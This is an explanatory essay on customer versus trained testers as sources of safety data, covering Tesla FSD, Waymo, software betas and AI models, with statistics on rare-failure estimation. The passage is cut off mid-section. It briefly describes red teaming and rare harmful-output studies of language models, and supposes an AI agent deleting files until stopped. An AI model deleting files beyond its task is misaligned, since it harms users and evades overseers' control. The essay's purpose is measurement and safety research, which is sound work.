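# Paying customers and trained testers as sources of safety data

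## Two groups who find failures, and the dispute over them

Developers of cars, software and AI models miss some faults before other people start using the product, and they learn about many of these from customers and trained testers. Customers run into failures by chance as they use an unfinished version in everyday life, while trained testers, who are usually paid, examine it under a set procedure. Companies differ in how much they rely on each group, and some safety engineers object to customers testing products, which they would leave to professionals.

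A Tesla owner, for example, may pay up to $99 a month for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, software that steers, brakes and changes lanes on the way to a destination. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's owner's manual, tells the driver to watch the road throughout and adds: "You are driving Model S at all times." If she brakes because the car is about to roll through a stop sign, FSD switches off and a prompt appears with four possible reasons: Preference, Discomfort, Navigation or Critical. Since late April 2026, the prompt has stayed on the screen until the driver picks one or records a voice note, according to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on 'Full Self-Driving'*. Some owners tap any button to get rid of it.

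AVSC (2019), a guide by an industry group called the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, describes a routine for trained operators who drive prototypes on planned test routes. Before setting off, operators are told what has changed in the software since their last trip and where it is known to be weak, and they check the tyres and sensors. They may not touch their phones, and they take a 15-minute break every two hours. At the end of the shift, they go through each unplanned takeover with engineers.

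### Who counts as a tester

The owner is a customer tester, meaning a member of the public, usually a paying customer, who uses an unfinished product for her own purposes and so produces data about it. The operator is a trained tester, meaning someone a developer selects, instructs and usually pays to examine or supervise a product under a set procedure. One company can have both. In *AI Safety Operator*, a Chicago job advert from June 2026, Tesla seeks people to drive an engineering vehicle six to eight hours a day in a designated area and write a detailed report on each day's driving.

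Arguments about testing often confuse these two groups with people in several similar roles. A passenger can complain about a ride but cannot correct it. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, has described everyone in its driverless cars, including its own employees, as "passengers only". The names given to these roles can add to the confusion. Waymo has called some of its San Francisco riders "Trusted Testers", as Autonomous Vehicle International reported, although a trained specialist at the wheel supervised the city's early rides (Waymo, 2022). An incident in Austin in July 2025 showed the difference between a passenger and a supervisor. A Tesla robotaxi failed to react to an approaching train at a level crossing, and Hetzner reported in *'Elon is gambling'* (2025) that Tesla's safety observer stopped the car. The passenger, Joe Tegtmeyer, described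 the incident on X and praised the service.

Employee volunteers are harder to classify because they resemble customers in skill but accept conditions like those of trained testers. In the autumn of 2012, Google lent its Lexus test cars to employees from outside the project, who let the software drive the freeway part of their commute. They used the cars for their own purposes, as customers would, but they had signed forms promising to pay attention and knew that a camera was filming them.

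AI companies also use crowd workers, whom an online platform pays by the task to rate a model's answers or try to make it break its rules. Crowd workers get instructions but often little screening or training, so they fall between the two groups. A contracted expert, such as a biologist or security specialist whom a developer hires to probe a model for a few weeks, is a trained tester whose training is mostly in her own field. A contract alone does not make someone an expert. The Star's *Waymo's long-term commitment to safety drivers in autonomous cars* (2020) reports that Waymo signed a multiyear agreement for test drivers with Transdev North America, which also supplies bus drivers and streetcar conductors.

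FSD subscribers pay to use the software, while employers pay test drivers, and this affects who is in each group and what they expect. Subscribers have a suitable car and think the software is worth the fee. Those who come to distrust it can cancel, after which they produce no more data. For test drivers, AVSC recommends that employers require at least three years of driving experience, a record free of serious violations, and a drug test, and use interviews to find candidates who like new technology without being "naively confident" in it. A driver chosen this way should expect the system to fail, whereas a customer has some reason to expect a purchased product to work.

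Not all customers feel that they are testing. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Helps a Customer Maintain Independence* (2026) describes a 93-year-old woman who uses the software for errands, appointments and visits to a son 400 miles away. By contrast, Hetzner describes the owners behind the FSD Community Tracker as entering problems on the car's screen during the drive and competing for weekly recognition as top contributors. Most owners are presumably somewhere in between. The writer at Electrek has sent Tesla feedback for years and thinks the data is valuable, but objects to a compulsory prompt that turns subscribers into unpaid quality testers.

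### How three industries organise testing

SAE International, an engineering association, defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5, and the division of labour depends on the level. At Level 2, which includes FSD in customers' cars, the system steers and controls speed together, while a human watches the road and must be ready to correct it at any moment. At Level 4, the system does all of the driving and handles its own failures without needing a human to respond, but only within stated conditions, such as certain streets or weather, which engineers call the operational design domain. Because even a finished Level 2 product needs a supervisor, its maker can sell an early version and let the buyer supervise. A Level 4 prototype needs a supervisor only until its developer decides that it can drive without one. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb,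 Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo starts work in a new place. People first drive the cars by hand, then the software drives with a trained operator on board, and only then does the operator leave. Waymo runs simulations and closed-course tests alongside these stages. Tesla collects video from its customers' cars, and hundreds of workers in a Utah office mark good and bad driving in the clips and pass problems to engineers, as Reuters (2026) reported from interviews with former staff.

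Software companies usually begin with their own employees and professional testers, then open a public beta, an unfinished version for any customer who opts in. Apple, for instance, lets ordinary iPhone owners install early versions of its operating system for free and gives them an app for reporting faults. Some video game sellers charge for the unfinished product, under the label "early access". Much of the evidence comes from telemetry, data such as crash logs that the program sends to its developer automatically, so users can reveal faults without reporting them. Many developers finish with a staged release, in which they give the new version to a small share of users, check for trouble, and then enlarge the share. Few people object to the practice, partly because the harm from a bad beta is limited to things like a wasted afternoon or a lost photo library.

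AI developers start with automated test sets and with red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Some then offer a limited preview to a chosen or capped group of outside users before general release. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists external red teaming among the company's practices and includes limiting access to trusted users as an option for riskier models. Employees can also act as the first customers. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a new model exposed failures that tests before release had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added safeguards and then let employees back in. After a public release, conversations and user ratings also provide data on failures, though users don't report wrong answers they believe.

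### What testing produces

"Safety data" can mean a list of failures, an estimate of how often they happen, or an understanding of what causes them. Each requires different work, and a method that is good for one may be poor for another.

A list of failures is the easiest to start, because one video is enough for an entry and it hardly matters who shot it. Reuters describes a case in which sunlight bounced off a passenger's watch, blinded one of the car's cameras and shut FSD down. After a video of the episode circulated on social media, Tesla began a project on how sunlight can obscure the cameras. Someone still has to decide what belongs on the list. Former Tesla workers told Reuters that clips regularly showed speeding, which engineers and others higher up treated as a low priority.

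The watch video doesn't show how often such failures happen. To calculate a rate, a developer divides the number of failures by the amount of exposure, such as miles driven or questions answered. In mid-2025, the volunteers' tracker showed about one critical takeover every 340 miles for FSD. Such a figure describes what customers will experience only if the miles include the same situations as ordinary use, in the same proportions. Targeted testing deliberately departs from those proportions. A crew that spends all day at the worst junction in the city may find more failures than a thousand commuters, but its count doesn't give the failure rate for the city as a whole.

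The number of interventions can also differ from the number of failures. An intervention is a supervising human taking over from an automated system, and driving reports often call it a "disengagement". California's testing rules use that word for takeovers that follow a failure of the technology or that safety requires. In everyday speech people use it for any switch to manual driving, including one for a rest break, so AVSC avoids the word. A count of interventions would include an owner taking over because she prefers another lane, which is not a failure, and would miss the car drifting too close to a cyclist if she did not notice.

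To find the cause of a failure, engineers have to reproduce it, or at least reconstruct what the system detected and did next. The operator's debriefing helps, since he can describe the road, the weather and what he expected the car to do. A customer's car may have recorded the same kind of scene from more angles than the driver could see, but engineers won't have the customer's reason for taking over unless he gives one.

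### The positions in the dispute

Tesla argues that the dangerous situations left to solve are so rare and varied that only a very large fleet will meet enough of them. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving would take roughly 10 billion miles of data, and Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) reports that the customer fleet has since passed that mark. In its April 2026 release notes, reproduced in TeslaMagz's *V14.3.2 (2026.2.9.8)*, Tesla credits better handling of unusual objects in the car's path to "sourcing infrequent events from the fleet". Tesla also relies on a separate European engineering fleet, which had covered about 1.6 million kilometres, according to EVwire.

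In 2024, the newsletter Understanding AI also described the economics of finding failures, in an article that on the whole favoured Waymo. A paid driver who covers 200 miles a shift will report an average of four errors a shift if the car errs every 50 miles, but only one every 25 shifts if it errs every 5,000 miles. Tesla's customers cover those miles at their own expense. However, the article noted that Waymo's drivers document each takeover, while Tesla's customers mostly would not. The compulsory prompt of 2026 was evidently meant to narrow that gap.

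OpenAI defends early release as "iterative deployment", which means putting each model into use, learning from what happens, and applying the lessons to the next one. The company says it at first held back GPT-2 on the reasoning that, if powerful AI arrived in one sudden jump, caution with current systems would be good practice for that moment. It now expects a continuous series of improving systems and sees real use of each model as the way to make the next one safe. It therefore argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It accepts that some future model may be too risky to treat this way, and would then consider secure test settings or a small circle of trusted users. Its 2026 post on long-running models adds a more practical argument, that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

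The objection on the driving side is partly about skill and partly about consent. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, raised it in 2021, after Tesla sent owners a version of FSD that could handle city streets. Musk had urged those drivers to "please be paranoid". In *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Beta Software Used on Public Roads Lacks Safeguards*, Jake Fisher, who directs the organization's car testing, said that owners were "simply paying to be test engineers" without adequate protection. He wanted Tesla, at a minimum, to check in real time that drivers were paying attention. Tesla's 2026 release notes mention a monitoring system that tracks the driver's gaze, so the company has moved some way towards that demand.

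Bryan Reimer, a vehicle-automation researcher at MIT, pointed out that an owner has some idea of the added risk she is taking, but the cyclist in the next lane does not know that a test is under way and never agreed to it. A camera in the cabin cannot solve that problem. Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, an industry group, told Consumer Reports that it supported highly trained safety operators and that untrained ones might reduce public acceptance of automated vehicles. Selika Josiah Talbott, a former motor vehicle regulator, blamed federal officials for allowing Tesla's approach.

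Waymo's position grew out of the 2012 commuting trial. The volunteers liked the software, and within weeks they had stopped paying proper attention; one turned round at 65 miles an hour to look for a laptop on the back seat. Waymo says in *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) that these tests led it to give up on cars that need a supervising owner and aim for ones that drive the whole way themselves. It granted that teaching a car to drive itself is hard, but suspected that keeping a bored or tired person attentive is "probably just as hard". Members of the public would be riders, and trained operators would supervise until the cars could manage without them. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) sets twelve acceptance criteria that the system must meet before a major change goes on the road.

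## Theory: what each group can show, and at what risk

A product's failure rate depends partly on how people use it, so reliability engineers start with the operational profile, which describes the situations that arise in ordinary use and how often each occurs. Customer testers produce this mix of situations through everyday use. Trained testers can imitate it, or they can use targeted testing to look for likely failures.

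### Measuring a rate and finding faults

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car fails once every 100 miles in roadworks and once every 10,000 miles elsewhere, and that roadworks make up 1% of the miles people drive. Ordinary drivers will see about two failures per 10,000 miles. A test crew that spends half its miles in roadworks will see about 50. The crew finds failures about 25 times as fast, but its failure rate applies only to the mix of roads it drove.

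The failure rate among ordinary drivers is an unbiased estimate of the rate that later users will experience. Chance will push the estimate from any one trial up or down, but the average over many such trials equals the later users' rate. This holds only if the count includes every failure and early adopters use the product as later buyers will.

A developer can sometimes turn a targeted count into a rate by reweighting it. The crew drove half its miles in roadworks instead of 1%, so each failure there should count as a fiftieth, and each one elsewhere as nearly two. The reweighted rate is again two per 10,000 miles. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied it to AI models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more readily, sampled answers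 from the altered version, and weighted each by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

Reweighting works only if the developer knows the weights. A developer can compute how likely its language model is to produce a given answer, but nobody knows what share of driving involves sunlight reflecting off a passenger's watch into a camera. Even for language models, the weights apply to one question at a time. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so how often customers get harmful answers still depends on what they type.

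In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) work around the missing weights by inventing a population of prompts whose probabilities they know. They then estimate the probability of rare failures in stages. At each stage they keep the worst prompts and generate similar ones that do at least as badly. They multiply together the shares kept at each stage, so three stages that each keep a tenth reach a one-in-1,000 event. With as few as 200 runs, they could estimate how often a model produces an extremely long answer. But they generated the prompts with a mathematical procedure, and they warn against reading the results as the frequency that users would see.

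### When each kind of testing wins

Many software testers care more about lowering a failure rate than measuring it, and believe that looking for faults is the quickest way to lower it. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) examined that belief with a mathematical model, comparing testing methods by the failure rate that remains after engineers have fixed everything the tests exposed.

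In the model, a fault is a set of inputs that one repair would fix. Let q be the chance that an input from ordinary use hits the fault, and r the chance that a targeted test does. The probability that T tests drawn from ordinary use all miss the fault is (1 − q)ᵀ. A missed fault adds q to the failure rate that customers experience, so its expected contribution is q(1 − q)ᵀ. With T targeted tests, the expected contribution is q(1 − r)ᵀ. For a single fault, targeted testing is therefore better whenever r is larger than q. If targeted tests cost more, they are better when r times the number of targeted tests the budget allows exceeds q times the number of ordinary tests it allows.

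When a program has several faults, a targeted tester can find more of them than tests drawn from ordinary use would, and still deliver a worse product. In one example, a program has a large fault that one ordinary input in 100 triggers, and five small faults that one input in 1,000 triggers each. It fails on 1.5% of inputs, and the target is 1%. The tester sorts the inputs into six groups, one for each fault, and runs one test in each group. She has good intuition about the small faults, which gives her an even chance of hitting each of them. Her probability of finding at least one fault is 97%, against 9% for six tests drawn from ordinary use. But her chance of reaching the target is only 4.1%, against 5.8% for ordinary use, because she must find either the large fault or all five small ones, and only one of her tests can hit the large one. Frankl and colleagues use the term "debugger's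 nightmare" for the extreme version, in which a tester fixes fault after fault that customers would never have noticed.

Which method works better also depends on the number of tests. In another example, targeted tests are good at exposing the worst fault but rarely expose 19 smaller ones. After 400 tests, the expected failure rate is 0.226% with targeted testing and 0.250% with ordinary use. The rates are equal after about 1,318 tests. After 10,000, the rate has fallen to 0.07% with ordinary use but only to 0.19% with targeted testing.

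Once the remaining failures are extremely rare, a test team imitating ordinary use stops finding any. Frankl and colleagues conclude that only targeted testing then offers hope of improvement, though it cannot show that it has succeeded. They had a tester's budget in mind, and a customer fleet can run for far more hours. A fault that occurs on average once in a million hours has a 95% chance of not appearing in 50,000 hours of testing, but only about a one in 22,000 chance of not appearing in 10 million hours of customer use. Tesla's argument for a large fleet rests mathematically on this difference, and it's sound as long as the failures reach the engineers.

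Two simplifications in the model favour ordinary use. It assumes that someone notices every failure, which is harder to arrange with customers than with trained testers. It also ranks faults only by how often they cause failures, so it undervalues a targeted search for a fault that rarely appears but kills someone. Frankl and colleagues suggest applying the model separately to each level of severity.

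They also cite early results suggesting that targeted testing is less predictable, so even testers who do better on average would more often leave a program with an unacceptably high failure rate. Strigini and Pizza (1998) studied this question in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs* by letting the program's quality vary.

### What a clean record proves

A developer whose product has not failed in testing can still put a ceiling on its failure rate. If the product fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

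(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. If a drug harms none of 1,500 patients in a trial, it may still harm one patient in 500.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 test cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

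That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. To estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20%, a developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, the developer would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it, or about 500 years of driving for the same fleet. Showing the same improvement would take 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test driving alone.

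Tesla's customers have since driven more than 10 billion miles with FSD, so distances on that scale are now feasible. But the drivers were supervising, and Tesla changed the software many times over that distance, so the total cannot show the death rate of any one version driving unsupervised.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes the mileage figures from RAND and others for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes. This criticism has little effect on Kalra and Paddock's results, because their figure of 275 million miles did not depend on the normal distribution, and their 11 billion miles would include about 99 deaths, enough for the distribution to work well.

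The assumption of independence is a bigger weakness. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out that some software failures are neither random nor independent. A hundred cars running the same code may all mishandle the same unusual lorry, and a million miles driven without meeting it are no evidence of how they will respond when they do. Targeted testing is also limited, because, as Koopman and colleagues note, a system's passing a set of tests shows only that it is free of the bugs those tests can find.

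A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on an engineers' mailing list, thinks Kalra and Paddock were wrong to treat the car as if only its mileage were known, because a real developer has already taken many precautions and has some reason for confidence. The contributor and colleagues worked out how much driving adds to that earlier confidence. They found that strong claims were still hard to prove, and that the answer depended heavily on how much confidence the developer could justify at the start.

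Customers may also experience failures without reporting them. If only a share c of failures reaches the developer in usable form (the capture rate), the bound becomes 3/(cn). At a capture rate of 5%, a million customer hours without a report are no stronger evidence than 50,000 failure-free hours in which every failure would have been recorded. The developer also has to know c, which is difficult because it can't count the failures that go unreported. Drug companies face the same difficulty with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes regulatory guidance under which companies should not calculate a side effect's frequency from the rate of such reports and should use the rule of three instead.

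### Forecasting from small tests to large deployments

Language models avoid some of this problem because a developer can put the same question to a model thousands of times, whereas a driver outside a simulator never meets exactly the same traffic twice. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model. When they took only the model's most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A model that appears to have passed a question may still have a small chance of failing it, and it is useful to know how large that chance is.

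In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this information to predict failures at a larger scale than they had tested. The team, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, worried that a model could behave safely in a small beta test but reveal dangerous information once it handled billions of requests.

The method first estimates, for each test question, the probability p that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. It converts each probability into a score, −log(−log p), and keeps the ten questions with the highest scores. Extreme value theory suggests that, far enough into the tail, the highest expected score among n questions rises linearly with the logarithm of n, so the method fits a line through the ten points and extends it. A test of 1,000 questions can therefore forecast the worst of 100,000, even if the model gave no bad answer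 during the test.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that an underestimate can hide a real failure, while an overestimate causes false alarms and misdirects auditing work.

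The method reduces the need for enormous tests, although a factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety decision. Developers still need customers. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and they assumed that questions asked after release would come from the same mix as those in the test. People trying to misuse a model change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a more capable model. The team suggests drawing test questions from earlier usage or a small beta. Customers would then supply a realistic mix, and the developer would do the repeated sampling in private.

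### Harm per recorded failure

A failure on the road may hurt someone, so comparing the two groups requires measuring harm as well as counting failures. Harm per recorded failure is the expected harm during testing divided by the number of failures the developer learns of.

Suppose the product fails f times an hour and people test it for H hours. They will meet fH failures. If supervisors catch a share s of these in time, and each uncaught failure does harm d, the expected harm is (1 − s) × d × fH. The developer learns of c × fH failures. Dividing one by the other gives:

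harm per recorded failure = (1 − s)d/c

The hours and the failure rate cancel out, so the harm done per lesson depends on how well people supervise, how bad an uncaught failure is, and how many of the failures are reported to the engineers. A million customers produce more failures than a thousand, but the failures are no less harmful. A large fleet's advantage is that it runs into failures a small team would probably never see.

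In an invented example, a car fails once every 100,000 hours, and each uncaught failure does one unit of harm. Trained testers drive for 50,000 hours, catch 99% of failures and record 95%. Customers drive for 1,000,000 hours and catch 90%. At first, the developer learns of 5% of the customers' failures, because it relies on customers to report them. It then adds telemetry and learns of 90%. In the last case, the trained testers switch to targeted testing, which makes failures 20 times as frequent.

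| Invented case | Expected failures | Expected harm | Recorded failures | Harm per recorded failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained testers, ordinary use | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.475 | 0.011 |
| Customers, written reports | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Customers, telemetry | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0.11 |
| Trained testers, targeted testing | 10 | 0.1 | 9.5 | 0.011 |

Without telemetry, customers give the developer about as many recorded failures as trained testers do, but at 200 times the harm. Telemetry cuts the harm per recorded failure by a factor of 18 because it captures more of the failures. The total harm stays at one unit, since telemetry does not help drivers brake.

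The trained testers have a 61% chance of finishing their 50,000 hours without seeing a failure, because the expected number is only 0.5. Targeted testing solves this by exposing them to 20 times as many failures. They then record slightly more failures than the customers with telemetry, with a tenth of the harm. The total harm from their testing also rises 20-fold, but the harm per recorded failure does not change.

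The testers' result depends heavily on that factor of 20. They need a factor of about 19 just to match the customers' nine recorded failures, and they can achieve it only if they have a fair idea of where the car is weak. If the failure comes from a situation nobody has thought of, targeting may not help at all, and the first row of the table applies instead. Even when targeting works, the testers can't estimate the failure rate in ordinary use from their ten failures unless they can reweight those failures.

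The harm d also varies with the place and the product. On a closed course with a foam pedestrian, an uncaught failure may cost a few hundred dollars. When a trained tester gets an AI model to explain how to make a poison, she writes a report, whereas a customer might use the answer. So with an AI model that only answers questions, the groups may differ more in what happens after a failure than in whether they catch it. A photo app crash does so little harm that a developer can tolerate poor supervision and a low capture rate.

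### What an intervention hides

The formula treats s as a known number, but nobody can observe it directly. When a supervisor takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done next. It might have hit a cyclist, or it might have braked half a second later. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers analyse an incident to judge what the car would have done without the intervention and whether it would have crashed. This involves assumptions about other road users too, including whether the cyclist would have swerved.

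The error can be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that test drivers take over 1,000 times and have one crash. If every takeover prevented a crash, the drivers caught 99.9% of failures. If only nine takeovers did, the drivers caught 90%, and the true harm per failure is about 100 times what it seemed. A nervous driver makes the supervision look better and the software look worse, because unneeded takeovers are counted both as failures of the software and as failures the driver caught.

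Debriefing a trained tester can reduce this uncertainty. The same uncertainty arises when someone stops an AI agent halfway through deleting files, but a developer can often rerun the agent on a copy of the system to see what it does.

### Attention when failures grow rare

The catch rate s also changes as the product improves. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) argues that supervision becomes harder as the automation matures. A driver whose car does something alarming every few minutes stays alert. If the car errs once in several weeks, she has little to do and may react late or wrongly. The most dangerous stage is the middle one, when failures are still common enough to hurt people but too rare to keep a supervisor attentive. Once the software is nearly as safe as a human driver, even an inattentive supervisor may be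 good enough.

Better software can make testing more dangerous, as another set of invented numbers shows. If a car fails every 10 hours and its driver catches 99.9% of the failures, one goes uncaught every 10,000 hours. Engineers then improve the software until it fails every 1,000 hours, but the driver's catch rate slips to 80%. A failure now goes uncaught every 5,000 hours, so the risk has doubled even though the software fails 100 times less often. If the software improves to one failure every 100,000 hours and the driver catches half, one goes uncaught every 200,000 hours. Total harm has fallen, but the average harm per recorded failure is higher than at either earlier stage.

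Koopman and Osyk's curves are hypothetical too, and only experiments with real drivers can show how steeply attention falls. Their practical advice does not depend on the exact shape. They recommend that a developer become stricter about keeping supervisors vigilant and trained between the early and middle stages, even though the software is getting better. An employer can do this with shorter shifts or refresher courses. A company with a million subscribers can use cabin cameras and warnings, but it can't send its customers on a course.

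This also casts doubt on the 99% catch rate in the table. At one failure per 100,000 hours, a tester who drives 2,000 hours a year would see one every 50 years, or every two and a half years with targeted testing. If boredom reduced the trained testers' catch rate to the customers' 90%, their harm per recorded failure would rise to 0.105, almost the same as for customers with telemetry.

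## Experiments: what lay people and specialists find in the same product

Researchers have tested how much better specialists are than lay people at spotting a product's weaknesses by giving both groups the same product and comparing what they found. The clearest measurements of skill date from the early 1990s and concern software that was confusing rather than dangerous.

### Novices and specialists

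Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, gave 64 people a printed dialogue between a bank's automated telephone system and a customer who wants to move $1,000 between two accounts. The customer keys in a ten-digit account number, enters the amount as 100000 cents and confirms the transfer. The system gives the message "You do not have access to use this function" only after the customer has confirmed. The evaluators had to list everything in the dialogue that broke the usual principles of good design. Thirty-one evaluators were computer science students with no training in interface design, 19 were usability specialists, whose job is to make products easy to use, and 14 were usability specialists who also knew telephone systems.

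Nielsen combined their lists with his own into one list of 16 problems. The table shows what share of each group found each of five problems, and the average share for all 16.

| Problem | Novices | Usability specialists | Specialists who also knew telephone systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal comes only after the customer has entered everything | 68% | 84% | 100% |
| Customers must convert dollars to cents | 68% | 74% | 79% |
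| The refusal gives no hint of what to do next | 6% | 11% | 21% |
| Customers must press # even when the system knows how many digits to expect | 3% | 32% | 71% |
| The system reads back an account number instead of the account's name | 6% | 26% | 64% |
| Average of all 16 problems | 22% | 41% | 60% |

More than half of the novices found each of the three problems that Nielsen considered catastrophic, and he thought that fixing those alone would improve the system tremendously. Callers also forget to press the # key, but someone reading a printed dialogue has to know this to notice the problem, and only one of the 31 novices did. At these rates, a developer would need about 100 novices, or three people who knew telephone systems, for a 95% chance that at least one of them would mention the # key.

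For easier problems, adding more novices can make up for their lack of skill, but each adds less than one might expect because they keep finding the same problems. Five novices who each found 22% of the 16 problems together found 51%. If all the problems had been equally hard, they would have found 1 − 0.78⁵, or 71%. It took 14 novices to get past 75%, while pairs of specialists who knew telephone systems averaged 81%.

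The evaluators only read a transcript, and nobody tried to transfer money. The 16 problems are what the evaluators thought was wrong, so the list omits anything they all missed and may include things that would never bother a caller. Nielsen himself had overlooked six of the 16 until he read the other lists.

In *User Interface Evaluation in the Real World*, Jeffries, Miller and colleagues (1991) had lay people and specialists test a beta version of HP-VUE, a Hewlett-Packard program that let people work with the Unix operating system through windows and icons. Four usability specialists inspected it separately over two weeks. A professional tester watched six PC users who didn't know Unix. These users spent about three hours learning the program and two hours on set tasks. Two teams of software engineers examined the program using more structured methods, and each team reported 35 problems.

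The specialists reported 105 problems, and the test with lay users produced 31. Seven raters then scored each problem's severity. Of the 31 problems from the user test, 18 were in the most severe third of all problems and only two in the least severe third. Half of the problems the specialists reported were in the least severe third. The specialists still found more of the most severe problems (28), and their work took 35 hours, compared with 199 for the user test.

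Inconsistencies between parts of the program made up about a quarter of all the problems but only 6% of those the lay users exposed in the user test, perhaps because someone trying to finish a task has no reason to compare one screen with another.

The severity scores may be biased in favor of the user test. Its reports contained phrases such as "users had trouble", so the raters could tell where the reports came from and may have taken them more seriously. Also, a professional watched the six users struggle and decided what counted as a problem; the users did not write the reports themselves. Most customers who struggle with a beta have nobody watching them.

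### The value of one more tester

Customer testers usually outnumber trained ones, so it matters how much each extra tester adds. *More Testers* (Mäntylä and Itkonen, 2012) studied this with 130 students on a software testing course in Finland. The students tested jEdit, a text editor in which the researchers had planted faults. In the first year, 79 students had two hours in a classroom to test a set of features. A year later, 51 other students tested the same features for as long as they liked, and took just under ten hours on average.

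A student with two hours found 7.6 faults on average, and an unhurried student found 11.3. Mäntylä and Itkonen then merged the reports of randomly chosen two-hour students, as if they had tested in groups. Groups of five, with ten hours of work between them, found 19.3 faults, 71% more than one unhurried student found in about the same time. Two hurried students, with four hours between them, found slightly more faults than the unhurried one.

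Five students would have reported 38 faults if none of their finds had overlapped, but they reported only about half that many. Overlap also explains why each new person adds less than the last. If a tester has probability p of finding a fault, the chance that the first n testers miss it and the next one finds it is p(1 − p)ⁿ. Adding this up over all the faults gives the expected number of new finds from one more person. A fault that half of all testers would notice adds 0.5 to this number for the first person but only 0.03 for the fifth, while a fault that one in fifty would notice adds about 0.02 for either. The first few people therefore find the obvious faults, and later ones mainly add obscure ones. In the experiment, the second student added 4.5 new faults, the fifth 1.9 and the tenth 1.0. After 40 students, another one added 0.3.

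Each extra tester also creates work. The tenth member of a group reported about one new fault, along with roughly five to ten duplicates and one to four reports of things that were not faults, depending on the features and the time allowed. Mäntylä and Itkonen calculated the best group size by balancing the share of known faults that a group found against the share of its reports that were useful. For two-hour testers on these features, the best size was 17 if sorting duplicates took no time, and five if a duplicate wasted as much time as a false report. They warned that a beta test with more than a thousand people would overwhelm its developer with duplicates and false reports unless software handled them or the testers had very strict instructions.

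They also gathered figures from earlier experiments on software testing, document reviews and usability inspections, including Nielsen's. Adding a second person increased the number of different faults found by 25% to 78%, and by about half on average. The gain tended to be smaller when one person already found most of the faults.

The jEdit experiment cannot separate the effect of extra people from the effect of a deadline, since the hurried students had both. The researchers did not assign students to the two conditions at random, and the unhurried students reported their own hours. All 130 had learned the basics of testing, and more than half of their mark for the exercise depended on how many faults they found. Someone who uses a text editor to write letters would presumably find fewer faults per hour, so the figures are better evidence about the number of testers than about customers.

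### Three ways of testing one chatbot

NIST, the American standards agency, compared specialists' and users' judgements of AI applications in a pilot called ARIA. Five organisations submitted seven chatbots, each for one or more of three scenarios (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). In TV Spoilers, the chatbot had to discuss a series without giving away the plot; in Meal Planner, respect the user's diet; and in Pathfinder, give factual travel advice. NIST chose these topics as harmless substitutes for more serious ones. A spoiler represented private or dangerous information, and a made-up landmark represented the falsehoods that language models sometimes state confidently.

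NIST tested the applications at three levels. In model testing, an engineer ran a fixed script of questions, such as how to make Fourth of July hamburgers for someone with a nut allergy. Red teamers tried to break each chatbot's guardrails, the rules on what it should and shouldn't tell a user. Field testers simply used the chatbots. They were told to plan a meal or trip to suit their own preferences and to stop once they had the information they needed (NIST 2025 reprints the instructions).

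*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a red-teaming exercise run by the non-profit Humane Intelligence in autumn 2024. Instead of using a professional team, Humane Intelligence opened the exercise to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. It was one of several public red-teaming events that year. The organisers believed that a company's own team is often too uniform and focuses on the kinds of harm the developer has already named.

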